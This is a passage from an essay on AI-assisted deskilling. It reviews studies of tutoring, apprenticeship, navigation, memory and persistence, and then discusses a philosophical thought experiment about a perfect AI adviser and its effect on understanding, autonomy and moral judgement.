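Hints seem safer than answers, since the Turkish tutor did no harm, unlike the chatbot. But the tutor also had the right solutions, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the hints. Some learners also did well after seeing complete answers, including the customer-service agents and the two programmers who had the assistant write code and then asked about it.

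An unaided test gives people a reason to learn, but it was not enough for the Turkish students, most of whom asked the chatbot for answers despite a graded exam at the end of every session. The customer-service agents kept some of their gains without any scheduled test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some support for tests, based on the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Users whose practice looked more like the work of AI improved more slowly, except among those linked to teams for two contests that prohibit AI. Preparing for such a contest may have made them do their own practice, but the researchers think it more likely that the contests selected people who already did, since those who let AI do their practice would not have qualified.

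Among other things, the Harvard tutor encouraged learners to attempt a problem before asking for help. An attempt can show learners what they don't understand, and it makes an explanation easier to use. It can't be essential, because the two programmers with the highest scores asked for help first. It also isn't enough, because the programmers who kept asking the assistant to fix their own code scored lowest.

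These results make most sense if people learn by doing the thinking that the later task requires, whether before or after they see the answer. This would also explain why the English pupils who used calculators throughout primary school still became good at arithmetic, since their teachers had them keep practising mental arithmetic. But as Tsipursky points out, the school and customer-service studies did not test the possible explanations against each other. To be safe, a teacher can require students to make an attempt, offer hints, and test them without AI, but nobody yet knows how much each of these helps students learn.

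### Where future senior workers would come from

In many professions, people learn to do senior work by first doing junior work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how beginners start with limited tasks, learn from review and mentoring, and gradually acquire the judgement they need for more responsibility. If AI takes over the limited tasks, employers may stop hiring beginners or may give them work that teaches them less. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that both could happen to software developers at once.

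There are signs of the first. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) cites a reported 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That figure measures employment, not skills, and employers also cut junior hiring for other reasons. There is even less evidence of the second. Tsim and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of never-skilling among clinical trainees. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is hard to find. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of workers but don't show whether they are learning, while experiments measure learning only on a small scale.

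A shortage of senior workers would take years to appear. In a profession with 1,000 senior members who each serve for 25 years, about 40 retire every year. If training takes eight years and half of the juniors drop out, employers must hire 80 juniors a year to replace them. If they hire only 40, the number of senior members stays the same for eight years. After that, only 20 people a year replace the 40 who retire, and ten years later the profession has 800 senior members. If employers then go back to hiring 80 juniors a year, the number of senior members will still fall to 640 before the first of those juniors qualify.

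An individual employer has little reason to make sure juniors learn these skills. Not hiring juniors saves their wages immediately, and any it trains may leave for a competitor. Singh and colleagues model the same risk for firms that keep workers in practice.

### Proposals to rebuild apprenticeship

One proposal is to make checking AI the new entry-level job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches such a career in a call centre. A worker would start by answering calls, move on to difficult calls that others escalate, then evaluate quality, design the AI's conversations, and finally supervise operations. Beginners would practise mainly on the AI's output rather than on routine calls. The paper leaves open whether firms would pay for this or would hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

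People may not learn enough from correcting an AI's work to correct it well. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who had AI fell furthest behind the others on debugging. Beginners also need someone more skilled to tell them whether a correction is right. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* raises a similar objection to having junior developers write specifications, the detailed descriptions from which an AI system produces code, because writing a precise specification already requires a deep understanding of code.

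*The Capability Transfer* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of a firm that if AI does all the routine work, juniors must learn on the hardest work, without help, because that is all that remains for people. Firms used to get cheap labour from their apprentices, but now they would have to accept worse work while the juniors learn. The paper argues that only firms willing to do this will still produce their own senior staff.

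I doubt that hard, real work is the only way left to learn. Pupils learn algebra from problems whose answers are at the back of the book. A junior lawyer could mark up a lease herself and compare it with the AI's version, and the firm could send the client the better one. The firm would pay for her time but wouldn't bear the consequences of her mistakes. She wouldn't experience being responsible for the result, which is part of becoming an expert under the model, so she would need some real cases later.

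Practice without AI needs supervision. In an early trial for Shen and Tamkin's study, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, about a quarter of that group did so despite explicit warnings. The practice need not cover every task, since, as Tsim and colleagues point out, a trainee may be ready to use AI for one task while still needing to practise another without it.

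If firms won't pay for training that benefits their competitors, governments could. *Dream machine* (2026), which is about creative work, mentions state training credits attached to incentives for investing in AI, but warns that existing programmes mostly teach people to use AI rather than the underlying craft. A designer who learns only to operate an image generator may still not know why one layout works better than another.

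### Whether the senior role will still exist

AI may be able to do the senior work before the shortage arrives. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that a junior developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until sometime between 2030 and 2035. If AI systems can design and check software better than any senior developer by then, nobody will need the skill that the junior failed to learn. In the example of the profession with 1,000 senior members, there is no shortage if the profession needs 20 fewer of them each year from the ninth year on.

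This reply is worth taking seriously because AI systems have improved so quickly. But it requires AI to replace nearly all of the senior role, including checking the AI's work and taking over when it fails. If AI replaces only the easier part, the profession could be worse off than if AI made no further progress, because it would still need people for the hardest decisions and would have even less work to train them on.

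Since nobody knows how fast this will happen, training juniors is partly a form of insurance. Let *q* be the probability that AI takes over the senior role in time, *C* the cost of continuing to train people, and *H* the harm from a shortage if it doesn't. Training is worthwhile if:

*(1 − q)H > C*

If a shortage would do five times as much harm as the training costs, training is worthwhile unless *q*, the probability that AI will replace the workers, is above 80 percent. A hospital that might run out of surgeons should probably go on training them even if it thinks AI will probably replace them. A shortage of advertising copywriters would do a company much less harm.

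AI could also make the insurance cheaper. If tutors like the one at Harvard can shorten training from eight years to four, a profession can wait longer before deciding how many juniors it needs, and recover sooner if it guesses wrong. But juniors would still spend years learning a skill that employers may no longer want by the time they finish, and they are unlikely to do so unless someone pays them well while they learn.

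## Whether giving up one task weakens thinking in general

The third condition of the argument from need can also fail for people who finished their training long ago, if losing one skill damages others they still need. Suppose an experienced lawyer stops reading leases because an AI system summarises them for her. She will probably get slower at reading leases, which her firm can tolerate. It would be worse if she also negotiated less well, because negotiating draws on the same knowledge, and worse still if she lost the patience to work through any difficult document.

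Few people doubt that skills fade without use, and closely related skills may well weaken too. People disagree about how far the loss spreads. Nicholas Carr is the best-known writer to argue that it spreads to thinking in general.

### Carr's argument

Whitehead assumed that handing over routine operations leaves people free for more important thoughts. Carr (2013), in *All Can Be Lost*, replies that Whitehead was writing when machines wove cloth and added numbers, whereas software now also analyses, judges and makes decisions. Together with his later book *The Glass Cage*, the article supports an argument with four steps:

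1. People learn and remember more when they do the work of a task themselves.
2. Software that does the work for them removes this benefit, so they know less about the task and become worse at it.
3. Software is taking over more and more of the observing, analysing and judging that skilled work requires.
4. So people who rely on it lose the ability to think deeply about anything.

The first step rests on the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better if they produce it than if they read it. *Larry Jacoby*, an appreciation of the psychologist's early research, describes an experiment from 1978. People either read a pair of words such as "foot" and "shoe", or saw the second word with two letters missing and completed it. When later given the first word as a cue, they recalled 26 percent of the words they had read and 57 percent of those they had completed. If they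 had read a pair immediately before completing it, they recalled only 47 percent, despite having seen it twice.

The effect is well established for simple material. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. Results for longer texts are less consistent. Schindler and Richter (2025), in *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?*, report that putting scrambled sentences in order considerably improved learning from explanatory texts on average, but several studies found no benefit.

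Carr goes further, writing that skill requires "struggle". According to *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning*, the same meta-analysis found that the benefit did not depend on how difficult the task was, while *Undesirable Difficulty Effects* reports that it was larger for simple tasks. The two accounts conflict, but in both, struggling harder does not increase the benefit. People seem to gain by producing the answer, even when that is easy.

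### The puzzle experiments

For the second step, Carr relies mainly on a puzzle experiment by the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen. *Does context sensitivity in the interface help?* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Schijf, 2004) describes the experiment, in which 30 people had to move blue and yellow balls between two boxes in a dish that held at most three. Blue balls could not outnumber yellow ones in the dish or in either box. For half the participants, the software greyed out any button that would break a rule. The others could click on anything, but an illegal move produced an error message and they had to undo it.

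*The Over-Assisting Interface* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Schijf, 2004) reports that the people with help and those without it did not differ significantly in speed or number of moves at any stage of the first session, although Carr writes that those with help made quicker progress at the start. Everyone learned to solve the puzzle, but the people with help understood it less well. Only 60 percent of them could identify its central rule afterwards, compared with everyone in the other group.

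Eight months later, 14 of the participants came back, seven from each group, and all of them worked without help. Those who had learned without help took an average of 432 seconds to solve the puzzle for the first time, and the others took 778. With so few people, this difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores differences in the direction opposite to the one the researchers predicted. The two groups did equally well after their first success, and also on a version with wolves and sheep. But on the classic version with missionaries and cannibals, those who had learned without help solved the puzzle 4.1 times on average, compared with 1.4 for the others.

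The researchers called this a pilot study, but a later experiment suggests the same thing. In *The questionable impact of an assisting interface on performance in transfer situations* (van Nimwegen and van Oostendorp, 2009), people solved a series of problems using software that either guided them or didn't, then switched to the other kind. Those who gained guidance worked as efficiently as before, but those who lost it worked less efficiently.

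Carr also cites an Australian study of accountants at three firms. Two firms had software that suggested which business risks to include in an audit, while the third firm's accountants had to pick the risks themselves from a list. The third firm's accountants understood the different forms of risk better, but the firms may also have differed in hiring or training.

All of these studies are about knowledge of the task the software helped with. The puzzle players had never seen the puzzle before, so they had no skill to lose, and even the missionaries and cannibals problem was a version of the same puzzle. The experiments support the second step of Carr's argument reasonably well, but a large gap remains between that step and his conclusion.

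### What Carr would have to show

Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they hand to machines, as he does at keeping track of his own spending. But he argues that to make a general case against AI assistants, Carr would also have to show either that the decline spreads beyond the task or that it affects an ability so valuable in itself that life would be much worse without it.

Carr has tried to show that giving up one task weakens thinking in general. He and others argue that the internet has already left people unable to concentrate, and that AI assistance adds to this decline. In support, Danaher cites research by the psychologist Clifford Nass, which found that people who often use several media at once are worse at ignoring irrelevant information.

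This evidence is weak. People who are already easily distracted may be more inclined to juggle media. In 2017, Wisnu Wiradhany and Mark Nieuwenstein pooled the research and found only a small association, which disappeared once they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Even if using several media at once does damage concentration, the cause would be constant interruption, which a program that sorts bank transactions doesn't create.

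### Krakauer's two kinds of tool

In Nautilus, David Krakauer distinguishes competitive tools, like the calculator, which weaken the people who use them, from complementary tools, like the abacus, which don't. He also counts slide rules and maps as complementary, since expert users can do without the slide rule and mapmakers memorise their maps. Satellite navigation is competitive, because people who lose it are no better at finding their way than when they started.

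By this definition, people learn nothing from using a competitive tool, but it need not make them worse at the task. Someone who could never navigate and has used a satellite device for ten years may be no more lost without it than before. Krakauer also needs the claim that people who could do the task lose the ability, which doesn't follow from the distinction itself.

In a 2016 essay republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher argues that tools fall along a spectrum rather than into two kinds. He also thinks Krakauer leaves out tools that people never outgrow but that don't replace their thinking. He compares the abacus to the training wheels on a child's bicycle, which come off once the child can balance. He doesn't expect to outgrow his notepad and pen, because they help him think much better without replacing his thinking.

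Asking an AI system to criticise one's own argument is harder to classify. Suppose a student drafts an essay against school uniforms, lists the objections she expects, and then asks the AI for its own. It raises one she had missed, that uniforms may hide differences in family income. If she works out a reply, she may look for that objection herself next time, in which case the AI has worked like an abacus. Another student pastes a rough draft into the same system and asks for the objections, then the replies. He may stop looking for flaws in his drafts because he knows the AI will find them. The two essays may be equally good, so a teacher who wanted to know how the AI had affected each student would have to give them both a new argument and see how many flaws they find alone.

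*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. In it, 111 people finished a game of Othello with an AI coach that would reveal the best next move on request, then played two similar endings alone. Players who had explained their thinking to the coach tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and those who had asked it for the move tended to do worse (−0.22).

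The correlations don't show that explaining their thinking made people play better, since stronger players may have had more to explain, and the researchers had only rough measures of how good people were beforehand. They also selected participants who were good at writing instructions for AI and required each to send the coach at least five messages, so less skilled or less talkative users might do worse. Still, the results fit the case of the two students and the finding about calculators in English primary schools, where the effect of the tool depended on what pupils did with it.

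### Satellite navigation and search engines

Satellite navigation is a good test of whether giving up one task weakens other abilities, because it takes over one well-defined task, but people also use their memory for places in other ways. In 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers on finding their way through virtual environments. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory when navigating without it. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime.

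The follow-up is more informative than the first test because it measured change in the same people. But it included only 13 people, and someone whose sense of direction is getting worse for another reason may use satellite navigation more. The result is also little evidence that the decline spreads to other abilities, since the tests measured navigation. One reason to worry about a wider effect is that the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports navigation, also helps people remember events. To show such an effect, researchers would have to find that heavy users also get worse at remembering events, such as what happened at last week's meeting.

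The "Google effect" is the tendency to forget information that a computer will keep. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported it in 2011. In one of their experiments, people who typed facts into a computer later remembered fewer of them if they believed the computer had saved them. In another, people who had just tried to answer hard questions were slower to name the colour of words related to the internet, supposedly because they were already thinking of looking up the answers.

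A large project that repeated 21 social science experiments, published in 2018, failed to reproduce the result with the coloured words. The result about saved facts has held up better. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm reproduced it in 2021, but only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save the information.

Forgetting a saved fact is also different from getting worse at remembering. Storm and Sean Stone found in 2015 that people who saved one list of words before studying another remembered the second list better. At least over a few minutes, saving one thing on a computer freed some memory for the next, much as Whitehead would have expected.

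### The MIT essay study

In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna of MIT and her colleagues posted a study called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which people often cite as proof that AI weakens thinking. Fifty-four people wrote short essays in three sessions, 18 using ChatGPT, 18 using a search engine and 18 using neither. The researchers recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and estimated how strongly different regions were working together. These connections were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

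Neither result shows a lasting loss. People who have software write an essay naturally do less of the work themselves, just as a driver uses fewer muscles than a cyclist. Given the generation effect, we would also expect them to forget sentences they had not written.

Only a fourth session could show whether anything carried over. Eighteen people returned and swapped conditions, so nine former ChatGPT users wrote without help. Their brain connections were weaker than those of the group that had written unaided from the start. The education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone pointed out a simpler explanation. The unaided group had grown used to the task after doing it three times, while the former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the study.

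In a longer critique, Milan Stankovic and colleagues objected to the small sample, how the researchers analysed the brain recordings, and inconsistencies in how they reported the results. Brain connectivity is also an indirect measure of thinking, and nobody tested whether the former ChatGPT users had become worse at reasoning, or at anything besides essays. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to say the study showed that AI makes people stupid.

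### If training does not spread, why should loss?

Research on training suggests that practising one mental skill rarely improves unrelated ones, so giving up that skill should rarely harm them.

The first half of this, that practising one mental skill does little for others, is well supported. In an experiment that Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in 2010, 11,430 people trained on computerised mental exercises for six weeks. They improved at the exercises but not at other tests, even closely related ones. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on chess, music and memory training and found little or no benefit to unrelated abilities in the better-designed studies. London taxi drivers, who memorise thousands of streets, know the city far better than bus drivers do, but Eleanor Maguire and colleagues found them worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory.

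The second half doesn't follow automatically. Someone who already runs every day gains little from an extra mile, but would lose a great deal by giving up exercise altogether. Everyday thinking may work in a similar way. Suppose a general ability *G*, measured as a share of its maximum, depends on the number of demanding tasks *P* that a person regularly does:

*G = P/(P + 1)*

A person with ten such tasks is at 91 percent. Adding an eleventh would raise this to 92 percent, and giving up one of the ten would lower it to 90. Both changes are probably too small for an experiment to detect. But if the person gives up nine of the ten, *G* falls to 50 percent. The formula is invented, but it shows how handing over one task could be harmless even if handing over nearly all of them is not.

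There is some evidence that broad practice does improve general ability. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. School exercises many skills for thousands of hours, unlike a six-week program of puzzles. So the symmetry argument is strongest for a person who hands over a single task, such as budgeting or long division, and much weaker for someone who takes every question to an AI system.

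### Whether effort is a habit

Carr's defenders can also reply that people may lose something more general than a skill such as arithmetic. Someone who gets used to instant answers may become less willing to work at anything hard.

Experiments on effort give some support to the idea that giving up one task weakens thinking in general. Robert Eisenberger found that people rewarded for working hard at one task later worked harder at a different one. In a 2022 study by Georgia Clay and colleagues, people whose pay depended on their effort in a memory task later chose harder arithmetic problems, even though they were no longer paid for effort. If willingness to make an effort can spread from one task to another, perhaps unwillingness can too.

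Liu's experiments tested whether AI help makes people give up sooner. Participants solved problems with or without an AI assistant that had the answers. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip problems, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

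| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People solved fewer problems after AI help in all three experiments. The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The second experiment avoided this bias by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in how often people skipped problems could have been due to chance.

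In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, much like the people without AI. But users chose how to use the assistant, so these groups probably differed in other ways too. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they had not used it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the group that never had it. Using AI can't explain that difference, so the people who left the assistant alone were probably keener or abler. Similar differences may explain some of the poor results among those who asked for answers, although the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

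Practice could explain the lower scores without any loss of ability, since the other participants were practising fractions while the AI users were getting answers. But practice alone doesn't obviously explain why people stopped trying and skipped problems. The researchers suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they can. Or people may simply have been annoyed at losing a useful tool halfway through a poorly rewarded task.

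The main limitation for judging whether the effect spreads is that people were tested on the same kind of task they had help with, either fractions or reading. To show a general loss of persistence, researchers would have to give people AI help with fractions and then measure how soon they give up on something else, such as a difficult text. They would also have to test them again days later. Liu and her colleagues tested everyone immediately, and they warn against treating the results as evidence about all tasks.

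### Masley and Johannes on which thinking to keep

Much of the public argument is about the total amount of thinking people do. In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, a name he takes from Louis Anslow, Masley compares the fear that chatbots leave people with less to think about to the "lump of labour" fallacy in economics, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. Masley argues that one thought usually leads to others, just as a car factory creates work for mechanics. When he saw *The Lord of the Rings* as a child, he thought about nothing else for days, even though watching a film instead of imagining a story leaves an enormous amount of thinking to other people.

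Masley is right that there is always more to think about, but that doesn't mean people will think about it. A film gives its audience something to think about, whereas a chatbot that writes a complaint to an insurer may leave the user with nothing more to consider. A person could also think more than ever and still lose a particular skill, as a manager might after giving up programming.

In *Outsourcing thinking*, Erik Johannes (2026) concedes the point about the fixed pool but sees a different fallacy in the belief that it doesn't matter what people think about as long as they think about something. If a chatbot did all the administration on his research projects, he would have more time for research. But even if the chatbot made no mistakes, he would lose his sense of owning the projects and some of the knowledge he needs to make the larger decisions about them.

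The two writers often agree about particular cases. Masley lists five situations in which it is bad to hand over one's thinking. Johannes largely accepts the list, but he thinks three of the situations cover much more of life than Masley believes.

| Handing over thinking is bad when it | Masley's example | Where Johannes goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Builds unspoken knowledge that you will need later | Homework | Much repetitive, boring daily work |
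| Expresses care for someone | Helping a partner with a problem | |
| Is a valuable experience in itself | Thinking about a film afterwards | Planning a holiday or a party |
| Would deceive someone | Messages on a dating app | Most writing by one person to others |
| Concerns something vital, and you don't fully trust the helper | Very high-stakes decisions | |

This disagreement is partly about values. Masley is glad to have a chatbot find his recipes, and evidence about skill can't settle whether he ought to enjoy planning meals. Johannes says that his view rests partly on his values and doesn't depend on research into cognitive ability.

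The dispute over the first row is different because it concerns what boring work teaches, which is the third condition's subject. Johannes learned as a piano student that such work can teach something. He wanted to improvise jazz but kept playing the same few phrases, until a tutor told him to learn many existing tunes by heart. Memorising them gave him material to improvise with. Masley's own example is research, where he has chatbots find sources and then reads and checks them himself. He points out that human research assistants don't make researchers stupid.

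Both may be right about their own cases. Masley hands over the search but still does the reading himself, which is probably where he learns most. Johannes could not have handed over the memorising, because he needed to know the tunes himself. Researchers who employ assistants have also usually done years of searching themselves, so their example is weak evidence about students who start with a chatbot.

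Neither writer measured what he would lose, but a research group could measure it for the project administration. It could let a chatbot run the budgets and schedules of half its projects while the researchers ran the rest, then ask the researchers which projects were likely to overrun. If they judged both halves equally well, the administration was probably teaching them little that they needed for such judgments.

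## Whether thinking for oneself has value beyond its results

Masley's list of bad times to hand over thinking includes cases where the thinking is a valuable experience in itself. These cases do not meet the fourth condition of the argument from need, which is that people valued the skill only for its results. This condition is hard to test with real machines because their breakdowns and mistakes are reason enough to keep a skill, but a thought experiment can set those failures aside.

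### A perfect adviser

Suppose Ruth has an adviser that is always available, always right and on her side. Her father can no longer live alone, and she has to decide whether he should move in with her or into a care home. The adviser recommends a particular care home. Ruth follows the advice, as she always does, and it works out as well as any choice could have.

The other four conditions hold by design. The adviser never fails, so nobody has to take over from it, and it makes no errors for Ruth to catch or undo. If her judgement fades, she can ask the adviser about everything her judgement used to help with. If she still loses something by always following it, the argument from need can't show that her loss is harmless.

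Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, attributes a similar question to the philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, who ask what would be left to worry about if AI became technically perfect. One possible answer runs as follows:

1. By always following the adviser, Ruth gets results at least as good as she would get by thinking for herself.
2. But she ends up with less understanding, autonomy or moral judgement, or with a poorer character.
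3. At least one of these is worth having for its own sake.
4. So she loses something that the good results don't replace.

The first premise should be restricted to results, such as how well Ruth's father will sleep and what the home will cost. If working out a decision is good for Ruth in itself, an adviser that was right about everything would sometimes refuse to answer and tell her to think. Suppose also that the adviser would explain its reasons if she asked, but she never asks. The argument is therefore an objection to always following the adviser, not to having one.

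### Understanding

Ruth knows that the home is the best choice, because a source she has every reason to trust told her so, but she doesn't understand why. The philosopher Alison Hills described this difference in 2009 as a set of abilities. People who understand why something is true can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly. If Ruth's uncle needs care next year, she won't know whether the reasons that applied to her father apply to him.

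She can always ask again, so her lack of understanding won't lead to a worse decision. If understanding matters, it must be for some other reason. Matuschak's *What kinds of learning will be valuable* suggests one, which is that knowledge changes what people perceive. A brilliant jazz performance may sound like confusing noise to a novice, while an experienced musician enjoys the way it defies expectations. An adviser could truthfully tell the novice that the performance was brilliant, but the novice still wouldn't hear it that way.

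Appiah writes that the MIT physicist Victor Weisskopf worried about his colleagues' reliance on computer simulations. When they handed him their printouts, he told them that the computer understood the answer but he didn't think they did.

The main objection is that people already rely on experts for most of what they know. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that this is often more rational than thinking for oneself. If Ruth has good reason to believe that her father's doctor has good reason to prescribe a drug, she has good reason to believe her father should take it, even if she couldn't follow the evidence. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Appiah makes a similar point about Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem partly by using results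 he trusted but had not reproduced. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because flying has a good safety record.

Hardwig is right that people can have good reason to believe things they don't understand, but that doesn't show that understanding is worth nothing to them. Ordinary reliance on experts is limited in ways that Ruth's reliance on her adviser is not. A patient may defer to her doctor about drugs but understand her own work and family, and somebody understands the drug. Appiah describes Wiles as understanding his proof as a whole even though he hadn't worked out every part himself. If everyone followed a perfect adviser about everything, perhaps nobody would understand anything.

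So Hardwig's argument refutes the view that people should work everything out for themselves, but it is compatible with the view that they should understand some things. It doesn't settle which things, and someone who wants to understand jazz but not pharmacology isn't making a mistake.

### Autonomy

Danaher assesses AI assistants using the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy. An autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form plans and find ways to carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. An assistant can help or harm each of these. Narrowing 200 care homes to five may help somebody who would otherwise give up, but the assistant reduces that person's independence if it picks the five that pay it a commission.

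Ruth's adviser doesn't manipulate her, and it leaves her every option she had before. Her ability to plan is at greater risk, since she no longer practises it. Even if she kept it, she would fall short of Raz's ideal, because he thinks autonomous people must use their abilities to choose the life they lead.

John Stuart Mill considered almost the same case in *On Liberty* (1859). He granted that someone might be guided onto a good path and kept out of harm's way without using his own judgement, but asked, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" Hedoin's *AI and Individuality* takes another of Mill's concerns, how people turn information into ideas of their own, and applies it to AI.

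A defender of the adviser can reply that Ruth chose to follow it. People hire accountants without becoming less autonomous, and a person who knows that she is bad with money may be exercising good judgement when she lets someone else manage it. This reply works for one area of life, but if Ruth hands over every decision, the only choice she has made herself is to follow the adviser.

Even an adviser that is on Ruth's side may not be able to simply follow her wishes, because, as Matuschak observes, people often find out what they want by doing the task. Ruth may start out wanting her father to be safe, then visit some homes and discover that she cares more about his having a garden. If she never thinks about it, the adviser has to work out what she would have wanted. However well it predicts, there is no single answer if she would have reached one conclusion by visiting the homes and a different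 one by talking to her brother. The adviser then has to choose between those conclusions, so it partly settles what she cares about as well as how to get it. This is a stronger reason for Ruth to do some of her own thinking than the risk that she will forget how to plan, because it applies even if she forgets nothing.

### Whether the adviser could be part of her mind

Perhaps Ruth is thinking for herself after all, if the adviser counts as part of her mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes things down in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. If they are right, the adviser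 might likewise be part of Ruth's judgement.

Otto's notebook meets four conditions. He always has it with him, he can easily get information from it, he automatically trusts what is written in it, and he consciously accepted the information in the past. The adviser meets the first three but not the fourth, because it gives Ruth conclusions she has never considered. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past acceptance is essential. But if it isn't, Ruth would already believe every conclusion the adviser could give her, including answers to questions she has never thought of, which is hard to accept.

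Ruth could still lose something even if the adviser is part of her mind. A person can have a good memory and never reflect on what she remembers. We would still want to know whether Ruth considers the adviser's conclusions or simply acts on them.

In a 2025 article in Nature Communications, Clark argues that people have always thought with the help of tools, and he cites evidence that players of the board game Go became more inventive after programs surpassed them. But he also thinks people need to learn when to trust tools such as AI, a practice he calls "extended cognitive hygiene".

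Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further in *AI as Part of Self* and propose treating AI as part of the self. They warn against "unstructured delegation", where AI takes over evaluating and judging while people's own roles don't adapt, and they want people to keep setting goals and making decisions about values. So they would object to the way Ruth uses her adviser, even though they would count an AI system as part of her. Some of their reasons concern errors and misplaced trust, which a perfect adviser rules out, but their concern that people will stop judging for themselves still applies.

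### Moral judgement

In a 2015 paper on "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that moral skills, like other skills, depend on practice, so technology that removes opportunities to practice them may weaken them. One of her examples is robots that care for the sick and elderly. A woman who looks after her ill father may learn to notice when he is frightened but trying to hide it. If a robot cares for him instead, she may never learn this. Vallor thought technology could also improve moral skills, depending on how people design and use it. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she objects that talk of "superhuman" AI leaves out what matters most about being human.

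Vallor explains how people might lose moral skill. Philosophers who study moral deference, which means accepting someone else's moral judgement without working it out oneself, have debated whether that loss would matter if people still did the right thing. Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes the friend without thinking further. Most people find this stranger than taking a friend's word for the time of a train. Hills thinks this is because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor doesn't grasp those reasons.

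David Enoch replied in 2014 that refusing to defer can be selfish. If someone else is more likely to get a moral question right and a mistake would hurt other people, a person who insists on her own judgement puts those people at risk for the sake of her own moral achievement. Ruth's father is the one who will have to live in the home, so if the adviser is better than she is at working out what she owes him, she should listen to it.

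Enoch seems right about what Ruth should do, but she may still lose something by doing it. Ruth can satisfy both Hills and Enoch by following the advice and then asking for the reasons, which protects her father and still gives her a chance to understand. She has to choose between them only when there is no time to ask, or when she could learn to judge only by making mistakes that harm someone else.

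Some philosophers think that exercising judgement is part of living well, whatever it achieves. According to Yang, Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman base this view on Aristotle. Aristotle held that a being flourishes by performing its function well, and that the distinctive function of human beings is to use reason excellently, which includes *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. So if AI makes people's decisions for them, it takes away part of a good life, however good the decisions are. The argument depends on the claim that human beings have a function, which many philosophers reject.

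Yang accepts the value of practical wisdom but doubts that AI will displace it. Yang argues that because machines can't bear moral responsibility, people can't hand their moral judgement over to them and will have to stay involved. This is too optimistic, because a manager can be fully responsible for a hundred decisions a day and still sign whatever the software recommends. People who supervise AI agents already suffer from approval fatigue.

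Wood and Rebera would probably deny that a perfect moral adviser is possible. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), they say good judgement consists largely of seeing what matters in a particular situation, which nobody can reduce to rules. For instance, a targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers as legitimate targets but miss a reason not to attack them. Wood and Rebera argue that if such perception could be written as rules, someone would probably have programmed it already. But modern AI systems learn from examples, so they can do some things well that nobody can write rules for, such as recognising faces.

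### Character

Appiah is most troubled by constitutive deskilling, the loss of capacities such as judgement, imagination, empathy and "the feel for meaning and proportion". A fleet can leave celestial navigation to a few specialists, but nobody can be empathetic on someone else's behalf. He thinks the loss would show in shallower conversation, less tolerance for ambiguity and the use of stock phrases where people once searched for the right word, rather than in spectacular failures. A column in Prospect adds that learning teaches people to cope with frustration and to examine their prejudices.

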